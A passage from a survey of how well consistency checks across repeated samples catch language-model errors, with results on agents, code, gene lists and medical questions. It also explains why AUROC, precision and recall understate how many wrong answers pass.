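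Mehta ran every question ten times per model at a temperature of 0.7 and counted the distinct sequences of actions. A question was consistent if its ten runs contained at most two different sequences, and inconsistent if they contained four or more. Although this check doesn't use the answers, answers to consistent questions were right 82% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, and answers to inconsistent ones were right 41% to 65% of the time.

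Mehta also tested a check on the answers, which passes a task if three runs all give the same one.

| Model | Error rate before any check | Tasks with consistent actions | Error rate among them | Tasks with three matching answers | Error rate among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% | 77.5% | 13.6% | 61.8% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5 | 20.4% | 70.5% | 14.1% | 55.2% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.3% | 30.5% | 17.7% | 53.8% | 12.8% |
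| Gemini 3 Pro | 27.8% | 61.0% | 13.5% | 64.7% | 26.6% |

For Llama, comparing answers worked better than comparing actions. On 38% of questions, Llama's runs took four or more routes but most runs reached the right answer, and the action check rejects all of these cases. For Gemini, three matching answers were almost no evidence of correctness, while matching actions halved the error rate. Gemini often reached the same wrong answer by several routes, so comparing actions caught errors that comparing answers missed.

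The share of errors that passed the action check, calculated from the majority answers, was 61% for Claude, 46% for GPT-5, 32% for Gemini and 25% for Llama. As with trivia questions, the most accurate model repeated the largest share of its errors.

The results of a consistency check also depend on the model's settings. At first, Gemini gave identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs because the cloud service did not fully apply the temperature setting. If Mehta had not noticed and corrected this, the check would have passed nearly everything.

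#### Hard questions

Most of the errors that passed the consistency check came from a few questions. Mehta called a question hard if the four models, over all their runs, were right less than 40% of the time. That applied to 36 questions, or 144 question-model pairs. The model acted consistently in 61 of these pairs, and its majority answer was scored wrong in 52 of the 61 (85%). Hard questions accounted for 13% of all consistent cases but 78% of the consistent errors. On the other questions, 15 of 418 consistent cases (3.6%) were wrong.

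An agent usually finds the right paragraph every time on an easy question, so variation between runs is a warning sign. On a hard question, the agent may have no reliable way to reach the right answer. Matching runs then mostly repeat the same mistake, while varied runs sometimes include a right answer, as they did in 27 of the 69 inconsistent pairs. For three of the four models, consistent runs on hard questions were right less often than inconsistent ones, by four to six percentage points. The average over all questions hides this reversal because 132 of the 200 questions were easy.

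The reversal is less certain than it looks. Mehta defined hard questions as those the models got wrong, so consistent answers to them were already likely to be wrong. The scoring also accepted an answer only if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it, so it rejected "Pasek and Paul" where the reference was "Pasek & Paul". One annotator judged about 30% of the 52 errors to be right answers in a different form. With a more lenient score based on shared words, consistent runs were 9 to 16 points more accurate than inconsistent ones for all four models.

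The other 70%, about 36 cases, were real errors, so even after this correction roughly 60% of the 61 consistent answers to hard questions were wrong. Someone using the check can't set these questions aside, because identifying them required an answer key.

### Patches for real software

Coding agents output a patch, a set of changes to existing code. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four agents five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark where the task is to fix real bugs in open-source projects. A patch counts as right if it passes the project's tests.

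| Model | Runs that fix the bug | Tasks where all five runs submit a patch and none works | Share of failed runs on such tasks | Similarity of patches across runs (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 7 of 50 | 40% | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 4 of 50 | 16% | 0.42 |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 19 of 50 | 68% | 0.29 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | 33 of 50 | 80% | 0.31 |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, and 56% of the patches were wrong. Anyone who treated a completed run as a success would have accepted them all. Gemini has few tasks in the third column partly because it submitted a patch in only 70% of runs. Mehta describes this as honest abstention, but on every task where Gemini never submitted, its commands had started repeating in a loop, so it may have been stuck.

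Comparing the text of the patches would not have worked well either, because Claude fixed the most bugs even though its patches differed most from run to run. Claude's number of steps varied least. Across all 200 model-task pairs, variation in the number of steps was almost unrelated to differences in the commands (a correlation of 0.14) or in the patches, so an agent can look consistent by one measure and inconsistent by another.

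Mehta argues that the agents produce the same wrong fix each time, because the five failed patches for a task resemble one another far more than patches for different tasks do. This is weak evidence, since any two attempts at one bug will edit the same part of the program. A better comparison would be with successful patches for a single task. The test results are more informative. For most tasks, either all five runs fixed the bug or none did, and eight of the 50 tasks were not solved by any model. Some of those eight may have tests that reject a valid fix.

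In an extreme case, an agent using GPT-4.1 scored exactly 0.0 in all five runs of *SWE-NFI* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve code without changing what it does. An agent can also be consistent on each task without approaching different tasks in a consistent way. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that models that are more consistent on each task tend to be more accurate, but that consistency across different tasks does not track accuracy.

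### Programs compared by their output

Programs are easier to check for consistency than prose because a computer can run them and compare the results. In *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) used this to detect errors without a reference solution. They asked a model for ten programs for the same task and generated 1,000 inputs by altering the task's examples. For each input, they picked two of the ten programs at random and compared their outputs. They define the model's incoherence on a task as the probability that the two outputs differ.

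If two programs return different outputs for one input, at least one of them is wrong, provided that only one output is correct. Let E be the chance that a program gives the wrong output for a random input. The chance that at least one of two programs is wrong can't exceed 2E, so

incoherence ≤ 2E

If pairs of programs disagree on 20% of inputs, the model's programs must be wrong on at least 10% of inputs on average. If pairs never disagree, the bound is zero, but the programs could still be wrong. For example, suppose ten programs are meant to find the largest number in a list, and all of them start from zero and replace it whenever they meet a larger number. They will all wrongly return 0 for a list of negative numbers and still pass the consistency check.

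Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. The table shows four of the models. A task has an error if any of its ten programs gave a wrong output, and the check misses the error if the programs' outputs did not differ. The other columns give the average share of wrong outputs.

| Model | MBPP: tasks with errors missed | MBPP: wrong outputs, all tasks | MBPP: wrong outputs, passing tasks | HumanEval: tasks with errors missed | HumanEval: wrong outputs, all tasks | HumanEval: wrong outputs, passing tasks |
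|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60% | 26.9% | 21.5% | 72% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 29.6% | 20.7% | 28% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o | 28% | 27.7% | 16.4% | 30% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6% | 40.2% | 15.4% | 8% | 21.4% | 2.6% |
| Average of 16 models | 31% | 30.1% | 18.7% | 34% | 10.5% | 4.7% |

On average, the check missed about a third of the tasks with errors. According to the paper's abstract, the method identifies about two thirds of incorrect programs, but the detection rate is measured per task, and more than a third of wrong programs probably pass. In a missed task, all ten programs agree on a wrong output, so all ten are wrong, while a flagged task may include some correct programs. If 69 of 100 tasks with errors are flagged and half of their programs are wrong, the flagged tasks contain 345 wrong programs and the 31 missed tasks contain 310, or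 47% of the total.

Claude 4 Sonnet's programs agreed with one another so often that the check caught few of its errors. Llama 3.1 8B made far more errors, but the check caught nearly all the tasks where it made them. Among passing tasks, Llama's outputs were wrong less often than Claude's on both sets. Llama probably passed mainly on easy tasks, while Claude's passing tasks included harder ones, so this result doesn't mean Llama is the better programmer.

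Valentin and colleagues then varied the settings for GPT-4o. With two programs per task, the check caught 40% of the MBPP tasks with errors. With ten it caught 72%, and with 50 it caught 81% but took five times as much compute as with ten. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the rate from 54% to 81%. Using 10,000 test inputs instead of 100 only raised it from 68% to 74%, so the programs shared most of the missed errors.

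Valentin and colleagues say that the method produces no false positives. This is true of tasks but not of individual programs, so a developer who discards all ten programs for a flagged task will lose some good ones. The proof also assumes that the task description is clear. The researchers acknowledge that some descriptions may be ambiguous and some reference solutions wrong, which would also cause some correct programs among those that agree to be counted as wrong.

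### Gene lists from a table of statistics

In data analysis, a model can return the same list every time and still misapply a simple rule. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table comparing gene activity in lung tumours and nearby lymph nodes. A standard program, DESeq2, had already calculated the statistics, including a false discovery rate (FDR) for each gene. A lower FDR means stronger evidence of a difference. The models only had to select genes from the table.

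Riasat ran each prompt ten times. To compare two lists, she divided the number of genes they share by the number that appear in either, which gives 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common. Each model's lists were nearly identical from run to run. The table compares them with the reference lists from DESeq2.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genes with an FDR of at most 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
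| All genes with an FDR between 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| The 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Three of the nine stable lists match the reference, so two thirds were wrong by this standard. Two of the three matches are for the first task, where no gene met the threshold and the right answer was an empty list. Claude scored 0 on that task, which must mean that it listed genes when it should have listed none. Riasat's summary wrongly says that Claude failed to recover the significant genes there.

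In the second task, 35 genes qualified. Assuming the models selected too many genes, as Riasat reports, Gemini's score corresponds to a list of about 125 genes that included all 35, so roughly 70% of its selections were wrong in every run. GPT-5.2's score corresponds to a list of about 46 genes, of which about 26 were right. In the third task, five of GPT-5.2's 20 genes matched the reference. Some of the mismatch may be because the reference ranked genes by FDR alone, while the prompt also asked the models to consider the size of the difference.

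Claude seems to have a different problem. In a separate ranking task, it returned 20 gene names per run that were not in the table. If it did the same elsewhere, that would explain its scores of 0, and looking up each name in the table would catch these names without any statistics.

The stability was hardly informative, because Riasat set the temperature to zero, which makes a model's output nearly deterministic. Changing the prompt wouldn't necessarily have helped. She compared two versions of the third task that she describes as similar in meaning, but one told the models to rank mainly by the size of the difference. Gemini's two lists shared only three genes, possibly because it followed the new instruction, while Claude's were identical. A paraphrase check would therefore have rejected Gemini's answer and passed Claude's, although Claude's list for almost the same request shared no genes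 with the reference.

### Clinical questions

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models 150 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, ten times each at a temperature of 0.7. They report accuracy and agreement but not the error rate among consistent answers. The two reported figures do give a lower bound on the share of errors in which a model repeated its most common answer. MedGemma, a Google model trained further on medical text, gave its most common answer in 96% of runs and was right in 87%. Only 4% of runs departed from that answer, so at least 9 of the 13 percentage points of error, about 70%, came from runs that gave it. GPT-4o mini was 92% consistent and 79% accurate, so at least 13 of its 21 points of error came from runs that gave its most common answer.

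Among the six models, the more consistent ones were generally more accurate. The least consistent, OpenBioLLM, gave its usual answer in 73% of runs and was right in 55%. This study doesn't report how often consistent answers were wrong, but Pinhanez and colleagues' test of small models on similar questions does.

Bolla and colleagues tested whether the reasons a model cites affect its answer. They removed each cited clinical concept from the question, one at a time, and asked again. The answer changed in only 23% of cases, and even less often when the model had been consistent. They conclude that a consistent model may be relying on a shortcut. However, an inconsistent model will sometimes change its answer when the question stays the same, which makes its cited reasons look more important than they are. Correct answers also changed less often than wrong ones after a removal, perhaps because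 many questions contain several clues to the same diagnosis.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found that more consistent models made more clinical mistakes. They measured a different kind of consistency, whether a model applies a concept the same way when it writes something and when it judges what it wrote. For instance, they asked a model to write an example of a concept and then to judge whether the text was a valid example. They ran 12 such tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A model scores 0 if it agrees with itself as often as chance would predict and 1 if it always agrees with itself.

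They compared these scores with a set of physician-confirmed mistakes that language models had made in medical conversations. For each model and medical concept, they calculated how often the model repeated the mistakes linked to that concept. Among models with equal accuracy on medical exam questions, a consistency score 0.2 higher was associated with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The association remained statistically significant, but only just, after allowing for the correlation between observations from the same model (p = 0.036).

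This is a comparison between ten models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, consistency no longer predicted mistakes (p = 0.66). For example, one model might be consistent on 80% of concepts and repeat 30% of the mistakes, while another is consistent on 50% and repeats 20%. The more consistent model makes more mistakes, but if each model errs equally often on its consistent and inconsistent concepts, rejecting the inconsistent ones doesn't change either model's error rate.

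The result is a reason not to choose a clinical model for its consistency. It doesn't show that a consistent answer is more likely to be wrong than an inconsistent one from the same model, or that making a model more consistent would cause mistakes. The set of mistakes covers only known failures, so it can't be used to estimate an overall error rate.

The consistency score may partly measure a model's tendency to agree with whatever it reads, because the consistent reply is "yes" in all four tests of the model's reasoning. Mancoridis and Hitzig list this among the limitations. They also found that the association weakened substantially when they left out one of the four tests, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and must then recognise that the explanation is incomplete.

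## Why detection scores do not show how many wrong answers pass

Researchers who build consistency checks usually report AUROC, precision or recall instead of the error rate among passing answers. These scores help compare checks on the same questions, but a check can score well on any of them while many of the answers it passes are wrong.

### What each score leaves out

In the worked example at the start, 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, and the check caught 40 of them. It also rejected 60 correct answers.

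Recall is the share of wrong answers that fail the check, here 40 of 100. The share of wrong answers that pass is one minus recall. Right answers don't affect recall, so a check that failed every answer would have a recall of 100%.

Precision is the share of failing answers that are wrong, which is also 40 of 100 here. It describes the answers that a developer withholds, and someone who reads only the released answers needs the same figure for the other group. Given precision P, recall R and the base error rate e, a reader can calculate that figure:

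r = e(1 − R) / (1 − eR/P)

The numerator is the share of all answers that are wrong and pass, and eR/P is the share of all answers that fail. In the example, 0.06 / 0.90, or 6.7%, of the answers that pass are wrong. This calculation requires e, the share of all answers that are wrong.

AUROC applies to detectors that give each answer a score, such as the spread of its samples. Using the score as a check requires choosing a cut-off, but AUROC summarises performance across all cut-offs. *HalluScan* (2026), which compares several detectors, defines AUROC as the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of right answers the detector flags. This definition does not include the base error rate.

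For a check with only two outcomes, AUROC equals (1 + a − m) / 2, where a is the share of right answers that pass and m is the share of wrong answers that pass. The check in the finance study by Zhang and colleagues passed 92.5% of right answers and 60.2% of wrong ones, so its AUROC is 0.66. A hypothetical check that passed 42.3% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones would have the same AUROC. If 8.7% of all answers are wrong, as in the study, then 5.8% of the answers that pass the study's check are wrong. Only 2.2% of those that pass the hypothetical check would be wrong, but it would withhold 60% of all answers.

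### SelfCheckGPT and semantic entropy

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) introduced one of two well-known methods that made repeated sampling a standard way to detect errors. GPT-3 wrote 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about individual people, and then 20 more versions of each at a high temperature. In the best-performing variant, ChatGPT judged whether each of the 20 versions supported each sentence of the original. A sentence that few versions supported counted as suspect. Human annotators found at least a minor inaccuracy in 73% of the 1,908 original sentences.

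The headline result was a score of 93.4 out of 100 for finding inaccurate sentences. This is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision across all levels of recall. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that a detector giving every answer the same score gets an area equal to the share of errors. Since 73.0% of these sentences were inaccurate, guessing would have scored 73.0.

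The same detector scored 67.1 for finding accurate sentences, against 27.0 for guessing. This less prominent score is more informative about the errors that pass, because precision here is the share of sentences rated consistent that are accurate. Averaged over recall levels, about a third of the sentences that passed contained an error, down from 73% before the check. A reader who saw only the 93.4 could easily expect far fewer errors.

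Manakul and colleagues also replaced the 20 versions with the first paragraph of each subject's Wikipedia article. The score for inaccurate sentences barely changed, from 93.4 to 93.6, while the score for accurate sentences rose from 67.1 to 73.1. An outside source can catch errors that the model repeats in every version, which may explain part of that gain. SelfCheckGPT relies on the assumption that invented facts differ between samples. Manakul and colleagues list the narrow range of topics, sentences that mix true and false statements, and the computing cost as limitations, but they do not mention repeated errors.

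*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) addresses repeated errors directly. Its method, semantic entropy, groups ten sampled answers by whether they entail each other, then calculates entropy over the groups with the same formula as the finance study's consistency score. If seven answers share one meaning and three share another, the entropy is 0.61. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of question set and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated on exact wording.

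The method targets what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes answered KRAS G12D. They exclude errors that a model makes consistently because it learned a misconception from its training data or reasons badly in a systematic way, and they say their method doesn't help with these. A detector could therefore catch every confabulation and still pass every repeated error. For Llama 3.1 70B on trivia, repeated errors made up 32% of all errors under Tan and colleagues' sixteen-answer rule.

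Farquhar and colleagues measured AUROC on all wrong answers, including those the model repeats, so they describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. For a user who wants to avoid any wrong answer, 0.790 is the relevant score, not a lower bound. Leaving repeated errors out of the test would raise the score, but the method would not catch any more errors.

The score also depends on how often the test questions lead a model to repeat the same error. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.58 for semantic entropy on the misconception questions of TruthfulQA. *Semantic Energy* (2025) isolates the questions on which all of a model's samples had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always zero on these questions, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5. A constant score gives a precision–recall area equal to the share of correct answers, so the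 published areas show how often these unanimous answers were right. For Qwen3 8B, 25% of the unanimous answers were wrong on TriviaQA and 44% on a second question set.

Even with the same model and questions, a detector's score can change with the method used to mark the answers. In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a detector called Eigenscore had an AUROC of 0.816 on one set of questions when the answers were marked by word overlap, and 0.686 when they were marked by a language model.

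### How averaging hides repeated errors

AUROC compares a random wrong answer with a random right one. If a share w of the wrong answers is self-consistent, the random wrong answer is self-consistent with probability w. When the right answers are the same throughout, AUROC over all errors is therefore a weighted mean:

AUROC (all errors) = w × AUROC (self-consistent) + (1 − w) × AUROC (inconsistent)

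Suppose a detector scores 0.45 on self-consistent errors, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.91 on the others. If one error in five is self-consistent, the pooled score is 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × 0.91, or 0.82. These figures are close to Tan and colleagues' results for semantic entropy with Qwen2.5 14B on TriviaQA. They tested the two kinds of error in sets of equal size, so the pooled score must be weighted by their true proportions.

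A detector that scored 0.82 on both kinds of error would have the same pooled score. The pooled score falls as repeated errors become more common, to 0.76 if they make up 32% of errors and 0.63 if they make up 60%. But a reader can't tell from the pooled score alone whether the detector is mediocre at finding every kind of error or good at finding most kinds and unable to find one.

The difference matters when a developer needs a low error rate. Unanimous answers all have zero semantic entropy, so no cut-off can separate the wrong ones from the right ones. With the figures above, about 90% of right answers could have zero entropy. At a base error rate of 10%, the strictest cut-off would then pass 81 right answers and two wrong ones out of every 100 answers. The error rate among passing answers would be 2.4%, and the developer could not lower it by adjusting the cut-off.

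Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, call this limit a risk floor. They chose a cut-off that kept the error rate among passing answers at or below a target on one group of questions, then measured the actual rate on other questions. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, none of the entropy-based scores could bring the rate down to 15% while still passing a useful share of answers. When they set stricter targets, the actual rate stayed well above them.

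On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.88 across the four models tested. Qwen3 4B had an AUROC of 0.84, even though many of its answers, right and wrong, had an entropy of about zero. Adding a probe of the model's internal states lowered the floor in most tests. The main exception was a set of difficult medical questions, where adding the probe did not reliably bring the actual error rates closer to their targets. The four models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so larger models could have a different floor.

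### The same check at different base error rates

The table shows how much the base error rate matters. It applies the formula for r to four base error rates, each time using the finance study's pass rates of 60.2% for wrong answers and 92.5% for right ones.

| Base error rate | AUROC | Recall | Precision (error rate among failing answers) | Error rate among passing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
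| 1% | 0.66 | 40% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 8.7% | 0.66 | 40% | 34% | 5.8% |
| 20% | 0.66 | 40% | 57% | 14% |
| 50% | 0.66 | 40% | 84% | 39% |

AUROC and recall are the same in every row. Precision rises from 5% to 84%, but the error rate among passing answers also rises, from 0.7% to 39%. Precision can be high simply because the model is often wrong.

Conversely, low precision might lead someone to abandon a check for rare errors even though nearly everything it passes is correct. *HALLMARK* (2026) evaluates language models that check whether citations are genuine. If 2% of citations are bad, only 4.0% of those that GPT-5.1 flags are actually bad, but at least 98% of those it passes are genuine. The ranking of the tools stays the same whatever the share of bad citations, so a benchmark can help someone choose a tool even though it doesn't predict how many errors the tool will pass.

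Models can have a much higher base error rate on test questions than in ordinary use. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the background passages that came with some of their questions because the models made too few errors to study when they could read them. The error rate among passing answers in such a test is therefore a poor estimate of the rate in a system that supplies the passages.

Adjusting for the base error rate is only a first correction, because the shares of right and wrong answers that pass also differ between studies. In Ding's audit, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 52% of the graduate science questions. With the finance study's pass rates, 41% of the answers that passed would be expected to be wrong, but 48% were. A larger share of GPT-4.1's wrong answers passed than in the finance study, and a smaller share of its right answers did.

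### Wrong answer keys

As with the finance and trivia questions, some apparent errors may be right answers that a faulty answer key marks wrong. Faulty keys affect passing answers more than failing ones, because a model that has learned the right answer will usually repeat it.

Suppose that 2% of all answers in the finance study were right but marked wrong, and that these passed as often as other right answers. The measured rates would then overstate the problem as follows:

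| | As measured | With the 2% corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | 8.7% | 6.7% |
| Share of errors that pass | 60% | 51% |
| Error rate among passing answers | 5.8% | 3.8% |

Even if a model answered all of those questions correctly, the study would mark 2% of its answers wrong, and 92.5% of these wrongly marked answers would pass the check.

Faulty marking can be far more common than 2%. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. On three test sets drawn from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 such cases to the questions, the keys or the marking, and the other four to the model. One automatic marker gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the key gave √6P/18, an equal quantity. The model could have given a different answer on each attempt, so not all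 of these cases are consistent errors, but right answers marked wrong would often pass a consistency check.

The same team also reviewed the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts. After they removed the flawed questions and corrected the marking, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. If right and wrong answers passed at the same rates as in the finance study, the lower base error rate alone would reduce the share of passing answers that are wrong from 42% to 15%. The comparison is rough because only 116 of the original 202 questions remained.

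Easy test sets also contain faulty questions and answer keys. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) reviewed samples from 15 older test sets. For most of the sets, they attributed more than half of the models' failures to faulty questions or keys. They estimated that 5% of the items in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were faulty. GPT-4.1 was marked wrong on 6.0% of the GSM8K problems in Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase test, so many of the answers marked wrong under every rewording may not have been errors.

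But Vendrow and colleagues also found real failures on simple questions. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3, wrongly answered that "it" was the pen.

Wrong answer keys can also hide consistent errors, because a model's repeated wrong answer counts as right if it matches the key. Vendrow and colleagues inspected only questions that at least one model had apparently got wrong, and they acknowledge that they would miss a faulty question if every model agreed with the key. Ansari and colleagues' review of questions with no accepted attempts would also miss wrong answers that match the key. Auditing only the answers marked wrong can therefore lower a measured error rate but not raise it.

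Training on test questions could make models more likely to repeat mistakes in the answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers. One of them, which may have seen the test data in training, agreed with 78% of the labels that the audit had identified as probably wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. According to the audit, people also copy old labels into new benchmarks, so one mistake can affect several studies.

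A study of passing answers therefore needs a hand review of those marked wrong, where faulty answer keys are most likely to have inflated the count, and of a random sample of those marked right.

### What to report and how many answers to mark

The most useful result to publish is a two-by-two table of how many right and wrong answers passed and failed the exact rule a developer would use. Every rate in this section can be calculated from those four counts. Zhang and colleagues ask for the error rate among passing answers and the share of errors that pass, but these two rates are not enough to adjust for a different base error rate. If the original base error rate were also published, a reader could calculate the share of right answers that pass and make the adjustment.

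If a detector has an adjustable cut-off, researchers can publish the share of answers that pass at several cut-offs and the error rate among those answers at each. Phillips and colleagues call these coverage and selective risk. Farquhar and colleagues use a similar measure, rejection accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the answers it is most confident about. For example, rejection accuracy at 80% is one minus the error rate among passing answers when 80% of all answers pass. Averaging such figures into a single area under a curve hides the performance at the cut-off a developer chooses.

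Measuring the error rate among passing answers requires marking a random sample of them. If the rate is r and the margin of error should be d, the sample needs about

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / d²

answers for 95% confidence.

| Error rate among passing answers | Within 1 point | Within 2 points | Within 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8% | 2,100 | 525 | 235 |
| 20% | 6,150 | 1,540 | 685 |
| 39% | 9,140 | 2,285 | 1,015 |

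The sample must come from different questions, because answers to rewordings of one question often repeat the same mistake.

Estimating the share of errors that pass also requires marking some failing answers. The developer already knows how many answers pass and fail, because running the check needs no answer key. Multiplying each count by the error rate in its marked sample estimates how many wrong answers pass and how many fail. If the rates matched those in the finance study, marking 2,100 passing answers and 200 failing ones would give a margin of error of about six points on the study's 60% share.

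If n marked answers contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, because at that rate a sample of n answers has about a 5% chance of containing no errors. A sample of 300 passing answers with no errors therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, a rate much above 1%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no errors. A sample of 20 is far too small, since it would contain no errors 30% of the time at an error rate of 5.8%.

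Choosing the cut-off and measuring its error rate on the same sample makes that rate look too low, because the cut-off that looks best does so partly by chance. Measuring the error rate on a second sample avoids this. The marking must also be more accurate than the answers. If 1% of passing answers are wrong and the marker wrongly rejects 1% of the right ones, the measured rate will be about 2%, and marking more answers will not correct it.
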